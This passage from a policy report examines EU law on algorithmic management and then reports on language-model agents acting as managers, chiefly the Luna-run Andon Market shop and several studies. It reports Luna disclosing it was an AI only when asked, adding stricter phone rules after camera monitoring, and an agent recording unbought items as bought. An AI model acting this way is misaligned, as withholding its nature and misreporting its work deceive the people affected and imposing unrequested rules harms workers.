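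A person must make any decision to suspend a worker, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". A rider stuck in the 5 p.m. group still has an account but may get only an hour or two of work a week, and courts will have to decide whether that is as detrimental as a suspension. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, a supervisor might approve everything the system proposes in order to stay out of trouble.

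The evaluation carried out every two years covers more than single cases, and workers' representatives must take part in it. But the duty to correct the system arises only when the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights, so it would not apply to a matching program that lawfully leaves drivers waiting unpaid for half their shift.

Article 12 of the Directive comes closest to limiting the software's goal itself. It requires platforms to assess the risks of accidents, mental strain and repetitive movements, and bars them from using their software in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. Like California's warehouse law, the Directive sets no numerical limit. For a delivery company, it could reasonably be read to mean that a rider must be able to meet the deadline while obeying traffic rules.

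Article 13 requires platforms to consult workers' representatives but not to obtain their consent, whereas a German works council can withhold its consent to monitoring technology. Representatives consulted under Article 13 may bring in an expert of their choice where they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

The health and consultation rules protect only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. The rules on data, disclosure, human oversight and, in most cases, review also cover self-employed riders, so these riders may learn what the program weighs without any right to be consulted about it. A rider's health and consultation protections can therefore depend on another part of the Directive, which presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the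 platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

Customers appear in the Directive mostly as a source of ratings and, as in the Chinese talks, have no part in the consultation.

Courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information, so a company in Deliveroo's position could no longer count on keeping its calculation secret. Fines for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 that concern data protection can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same upper limit as in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Member states set the penalties for breaches of the other articles.

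### Three countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). About half of the other 24 were debating legislation. France's labour minister had said the country would miss the deadline, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

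The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot rely on it against a private company until the country has put it into national law. The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines go to the EU budget, so they do not compensate a rider whose account a platform has closed.

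Companies can still face large penalties under existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### Data protection and the AI Act

Employees in shops, hospitals and warehouses have to rely on laws that were not written mainly for them. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost any employer that processes personal data. It entitles people to a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, workers can usually demand that a person step in, and can contest the result.

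Italy's data protection authority used these powers against Foodinho, the local subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023) reports that the company had failed to explain the system to riders, ensure that their ratings were accurate and fair, or provide a procedure for obtaining human intervention.

An employer can try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a manager approve each one. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a ranking that managers nearly always follow, but it would not cover a rota that a manager actually revises.

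The right to a copy of one's data may also become narrower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. Had this rule applied to the British drivers who used such requests to measure Uber's pay, Uber might have refused them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which finds that the package would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU. The institute is aligned with unions, but the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment that could have tested this finding.

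The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit, promote, dismiss or evaluate people, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Suppliers must manage the risks and make human oversight possible, and employers must tell workers about the system before using it. A worker can ask the employer to explain the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them.

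The Act goes further than the Platform Work Directive on one point, by requiring the supplier's technical documentation to state what the system "is designed to optimise for" and how relevant its parameters are. But this documentation is for regulators, and workers have no general right to read it.

The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment.

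Even then, much scheduling software may fall outside the AI Act. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act covers only tools that meet its definition of AI. A rota program with fixed rules may not meet it. The GDPR does apply to that program, but mainly through individual rights. It gives staff no collective say over how much weight the program gives a refused request.

### The Quality Jobs Act so far

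The Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. As of 9 December 2026, it had not published a proposal but planned to do so on 15 December. The text is known only from leaked drafts, which can change before the Commission adopts them.

*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports by Politico and the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Politico saw three undated drafts, which would forbid employers to use AI to process brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Exceptions could allow monitoring for fatigue in high-risk jobs, but not for productivity. One draft would also require member states, after consulting unions and employers' groups, to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked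 draft would ban emotion tracking and dismissal by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems, and provide compensation for harm.

A ban on dismissal by algorithm affects only that decision and would not change a picker's target. The word "proportionate" could cover the target if national law defined what a proportionate target was. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that, a week before the act's planned publication, unions asked the Commission to rework it.

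Publication would only start the process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws implementing it came five years later. At the same pace, a Quality Jobs Act would take effect in workplaces at the end of 2031.

### Design, binding rights or neither

CEPS warns policymakers against overregulating tools that could improve jobs, but it still calls for explicit duties on developers and employers, including mandatory tests of how a system affects autonomy, predictability and fairness. It also wants workers to help define the problem, choose the data and agree on what counts as fair before the trade-offs are hidden in code.

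Aloisi and De Stefano emphasize rights that workers can enforce more heavily. They want the Quality Jobs Act to set a common minimum standard for all sectors and technologies, including systems too simple to count as AI. Employers would have to assess risks before and during use, disclose the data and criteria behind important decisions, and suspend harmful systems. Collective bargaining would then cover the design of these systems.

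Research by Eurofound, an EU agency, associates algorithmic monitoring of performance with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family, though this does not establish a cause. The Joint Research Centre found almost no link between stress and the automatic allocation of hours and tasks. The difference suggests that the law should regulate programs that measure people more strictly than programs that draw up their rotas.

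Both sides want workers involved early, but they disagree mainly about what happens when an employer refuses. Aloisi and De Stefano have the stronger case on this point. The hotels that stopped room attendants from choosing the order of their work already had software that allowed it, and the attendants only needed a way to get the feature turned on. Rights alone also have limits. The German couriers' council could block updates but could not see what the updates did.

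Employers' federations have generally opposed new EU rules on algorithmic management, arguing that data protection, equality and safety laws already apply and that more duties would raise costs and slow the adoption of useful software. Existing duties do overlap. A delivery platform with employees may have to assess the same dispatch program under the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and safety law, and one combined assessment would save work without making riders worse off. But an ordinary employee's schedule can comply with data protection and equality law and still be unfair.

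Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. A shop owner who has four employees and rents a rota program cannot disclose weights that the vendor has never revealed. Requiring the vendor to supply them would cost less than making each customer investigate, and the owner would also learn what the program had been minimising.

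## Language models as managers: instructions in place of a formula

If the shop owner replaced the rented rota program with a language model, there would be no formula whose weights a vendor could disclose. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text. With access to email, a calendar and a bank card, it can also act, and developers then call it an agent. The owner states the goal in words, such as "Keep wages down, but be fair about time off." The model contains billions of numbers that are also called weights, but none of them specifies how much a refused request counts against a rota.

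An observer can only infer the model's trade-offs from its choices. Someone who picks rota B from the four in the shop example acts as if sparing an employee an unwanted shift were worth at least €20 and an hour without queues were worth at most €15. But a model may pick A one week and C the next because someone phrased the request differently, and no single pair of weights fits both choices.

The owner's sentence also leaves out most of what a manager has to decide, such as whether a parent with a sick child gets priority. The model fills these gaps with what it learned from text about how people run shops and from further training in which its maker rewarded some kinds of answers over others.

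### A shop told to make a profit

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, opened a boutique called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased the premises for three years and put an agent named Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget, a company bank card and internet access. It told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could do "whatever it wanted" with the space.

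Luna added aims of its own. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, lists curation, supplier relationships and community building among the things the business depends on. It also mentions a book club. All of these could serve profit, but the instruction doesn't determine how much money the shop should give up for a book club.

The agent, Luna, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna thus put filling the posts ahead of applicants' interest in knowing who would manage them, although nobody had told it to.

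Luna also watched the staff through security cameras. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that after seeing a worker on their phone during a slow hour, Luna added stricter rules on phone use to the employee handbook. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called this "dystopian". Phone use in a slow hour can't have cost the shop much. The model may have reasoned from profit or reproduced a rule common in shop handbooks. If a formula had made the decision, one could look for the term responsible. Luna can give reasons if asked, but a model's explanation is also generated text and may not match what produced the decision.

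Luna was less reliable at basic scheduling. The Next Web reports that it lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. RetailWire cites an account in which the unstaffed day was opening day, and adds that Luna booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that anyone could be there. A rota program with minimum staffing as a hard constraint would reject any schedule that left the shop empty.

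Two customers, both doctors, visited in June and found Luna offline. The employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing the start-up. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local newspaper's visit in September, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The owner's real interest therefore seems to be research and publicity, which a failing shop can provide as well as a successful one. An ordinary shop owner would have changed the manager or the instruction much sooner.

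### The first dismissal

Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, a third late arrival comes after about four shifts, and a few lines of ordinary code would have flagged it. For months, Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Written rules are less binding than they look, because a language model can apply a rule only if it is in the model's input when the model decides.

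The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna at first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Luna agreed to dismissal after an Andon employee told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

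Andon Labs announced on 14 August that, to its knowledge, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. It acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, but its staff also chose the moment, supplied some of the facts and asked a leading question. The company later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones made the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This makes it less likely that the decision was a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show that any of them would have dismissed the worker without being asked.

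Petersson said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier, so a fault in the software kept the employee in the job longer. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was "the easiest job I've ever had", called the absent colleague unreliable and worried more about the shop's losses than about the firing. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* mentions advocates' alarm about "robo-bosses".

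Luna's staff get their main protections from Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company is their formal employer and guarantees their pay and legal rights. It also reviews dismissals, and Petersson said it would intervene if a decision were illegal or unethical. The model itself contributed some leniency and the suggestion that a person should break the news. At the launch, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added that this was true "for now."

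That review was not independent, because it was done by the same company whose staff had prompted the recommendation. It would probably still satisfy a rule like the EU's for platforms, which requires a person to make the decision to dismiss a worker. Guaranteed pay matters more from day to day, because it prevents Luna from raising profit by cutting wages or sending people home unpaid. An employer without a reputation for safety research to protect might not offer guaranteed pay.

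Reports differ on which model ran the shop. The Next Web and PYMNTS name Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the AI company Anthropic, while The Star names the later Claude Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs switched models between April and August, the staff got a different manager working under the same instruction.

### Twenty simulated projects

One shop can't show how well language models balance several goals in general. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, tested this in a simulator. A "Manager Agent" receives a goal, splits it into tasks, decides which tasks must come first and assigns them to AI workers and simulated human ones. It works for a "stakeholder", which here means only the client who sets the goal. The client's preferences enter as explicit weights:

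preference score = sum of (weight of each goal × how well the work meets it, from 0 to 1)

In the legal projects, governance counts for 35 per cent, compliance for 25, quality for 20, and speed and cost for 10 each. A plan that scores 0.2 lower on governance would have to score 0.7 higher on speed to compensate. The manager may not be able to see these weights and may have to ask the client about them. The weights also change during many of the projects, typically shifting emphasis from speed to quality to compliance. Breaking a hard constraint ends the project and reduces the score for obeying constraints to zero, and each broken soft constraint takes points off.

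The 20 projects included an airline's new route, a product recall and a university accreditation. Masters and colleagues ran each one five times with three ways of using GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT:

| How GPT-5 managed | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints followed (0 to 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took random types of action | 0.14 | 0.43 | 2.7 hours, with no tasks completed |
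| Reasoned before each action | 0.31 | 0.59 | 46.9 hours |
| Assigned every task at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 | Faster than reasoning in 16 of 20 projects |

Handing out all the work at once and then leaving people alone achieved more than continuous management did, and usually took less time. The advantage was largest in projects with many actions, such as marketing campaigns. Step-by-step reasoning followed the constraints better, especially in work with many documents and audits. No method did well on goals, constraints and speed together.

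The delays arose largely where later tasks had to wait for a human worker. A manager rewarded for speed therefore has a reason to give the work to software, and nothing in the client's weights discourages this. Even in the project on restructuring a multinational's workforce, the client weighs only quality, compliance, governance, speed and cost, although the project's checks include employee relations. Masters and colleagues want fairness written into the manager's objective. They suggest criteria such as envy-freeness, under which no worker would prefer a colleague's share of the tasks. They also warn that people may blame the worker assigned to a task for a failure of the whole system.

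When the researchers repeated the step-by-step test, the older GPT-4.1 achieved fewer of the goals than GPT-5 but was about as good at matching the client's preferences and following constraints. GPT-5 split up tasks about 14 times as often as GPT-4.1 and sent fewer than half as many messages. The more capable model was therefore a better planner, but it was not noticeably better at serving what its client cared about or at serving its workers. Another language model graded much of the work, which adds some uncertainty to all these scores.

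Companies have since released several generations of models, and later evidence is mixed. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson as doubting, in June 2026, that humans could run a vending machine much better than the company's AI. But in a live test that year for about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, an Andon Labs agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Petersson said such agents do well with a single task but become overwhelmed by a hundred at once, which is closer to what a shop or hospital manager faces.

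### Sharing out work

A model with no instruction about fairness still has to choose how to divide work. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models hand out maths problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients of differing ability. The study treats each task as a benefit to whoever receives it, like a trip for a driver paid by the job, though for nurses on a fixed salary, extra tasks would be a burden.

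Efficiency in this study is the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one recipient gets everything. If four workers share 100 tasks and one gets 70 while the others get 10 each, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 and fairness is 0.55. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency, averaged over 63 sequences of tasks:

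| Who allocated the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

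Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency and accept severe inequality. Every model shared out the work less equally than random choice did. But the most efficient model scored only 69.5 for efficiency, against 122.2 for the simple rule, so the models gained much less output from the inequality than they could have. Fifteen of the 20 had a lower overall score than random choice. One reason is that some models kept relying on the initial ability ratings even after the results contradicted them. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because they could see only the last three rounds in detail while the rules used running totals.

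Ten of the models then received different instructions. Threatening a penalty for high inequality raised average fairness by 0.08 and reduced efficiency by 6.3. Promising a reward for equal shares had about the same effect. Appeals to fairness as a norm or a value raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Requiring short answers lowered fairness. When DeepSeek-V3 had to justify each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

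An instruction can therefore serve the same purpose as a weight, but nobody knows in advance how large its effect will be. The same threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by 17.9, but raised the fairness of OpenAI's o3 by only 0.02. An owner who tells a model to "be fair" would have to measure the effect, and measure it again after switching models or limiting the length of its answers. The recipients in the study were smaller language models, so it shows how the managing models allocate tasks but not how people would respond.

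### Lower pay without protest

Unfair treatment usually provokes complaints, which can restrain a manager or alert the owner. An experiment suggests that software managers may provoke fewer complaints. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three rounds of ten minutes. After each round a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating set the pay. One AI manager followed rules about how quickly a player progressed, and the other had learned from people's ratings of recorded games; neither was a language model.

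| Manager | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on recorded games | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than human managers, yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair and showed no clear loss of motivation. Workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves felt unfairly treated by human managers, but less so by the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a machine's judgement. The other AI paid 60 per cent less than human managers, and its workers found their treatment less fair and lost motivation.

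The rule-based AI rated nearly everyone as intermediate and fewer people as beginners than the human managers did, so it wasn't simply harsher. Its ratings lowered pay because the intermediate rating paid only 20 cents. If that rating had paid 40 cents, the same ratings would have produced an average of about 36 cents under both the AI and the human managers. Most workers had also rated themselves as intermediate, so the AI's typical rating was the one they expected.

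The cut in pay thus came from the pay scale as much as from the software. The workers could not notice it because they could not talk to one another and compare wages. Employees in a shop can compare wages and stay for longer than 40 minutes, so they may be more likely to notice a cut. The finding still matters to an owner who relies on complaints to learn of problems, because workers may be underpaid without complaining.

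### What the model makers' rules cover

If training fills in what an instruction omits, the rules that guide the training also affect employees. Petersson warns that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. If so, the leniency at Andon Market may not last. OpenAI sets out its intentions in its Model Spec, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies revise these documents, and this report describes the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

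Each document distinguishes the business that deploys the model from the user who talks to it. The business's instructions normally take priority, within limits set by the model's maker. An airline, for example, may restrict its assistant to questions about flights. But a business may not turn the model against its users. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or take part in clearly illegal acts against them, such as unlawful discrimination. The Model Spec similarly lets a company ask its assistant to talk customers out of cancelling a subscription, but if a customer insists, the assistant must say that it won't cancel the subscription.

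Anthropic's and OpenAI's instructions do less for people who are neither the business nor a user. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards these people and to take harm to them into account, but not to represent their interests. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should treat the other side decently while working for its own side. OpenAI's rules protect these people mainly by forbidding harmful and unlawful acts.

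Neither document has a separate category for employees whom the model manages, so their protection depends on their role at the time. A worker resembles a user when asking the model to swap a shift, but is a third party when they appear on a security camera or when the model and the owner discuss whom to dismiss. Luna's job applicants were probably also third parties, and Luna told them it was an AI only when they asked. This is compatible with the ban on denying being an AI, but fits badly with Anthropic's broader standard of honesty, which also covers false impressions created by omission.

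The rules don't help the model choose between rotas A and B. They work like a few hard constraints against deception and illegality, and leave the model to judge how much a refused Saturday should count. An owner who wants something firmer can state a cap in the instruction, or have the model pass the rota to an ordinary program that enforces one. The employees can do neither. They have no contract with the model's maker, and neither document gives them a right to an explanation or an appeal, so they depend on their employer and the law for both.
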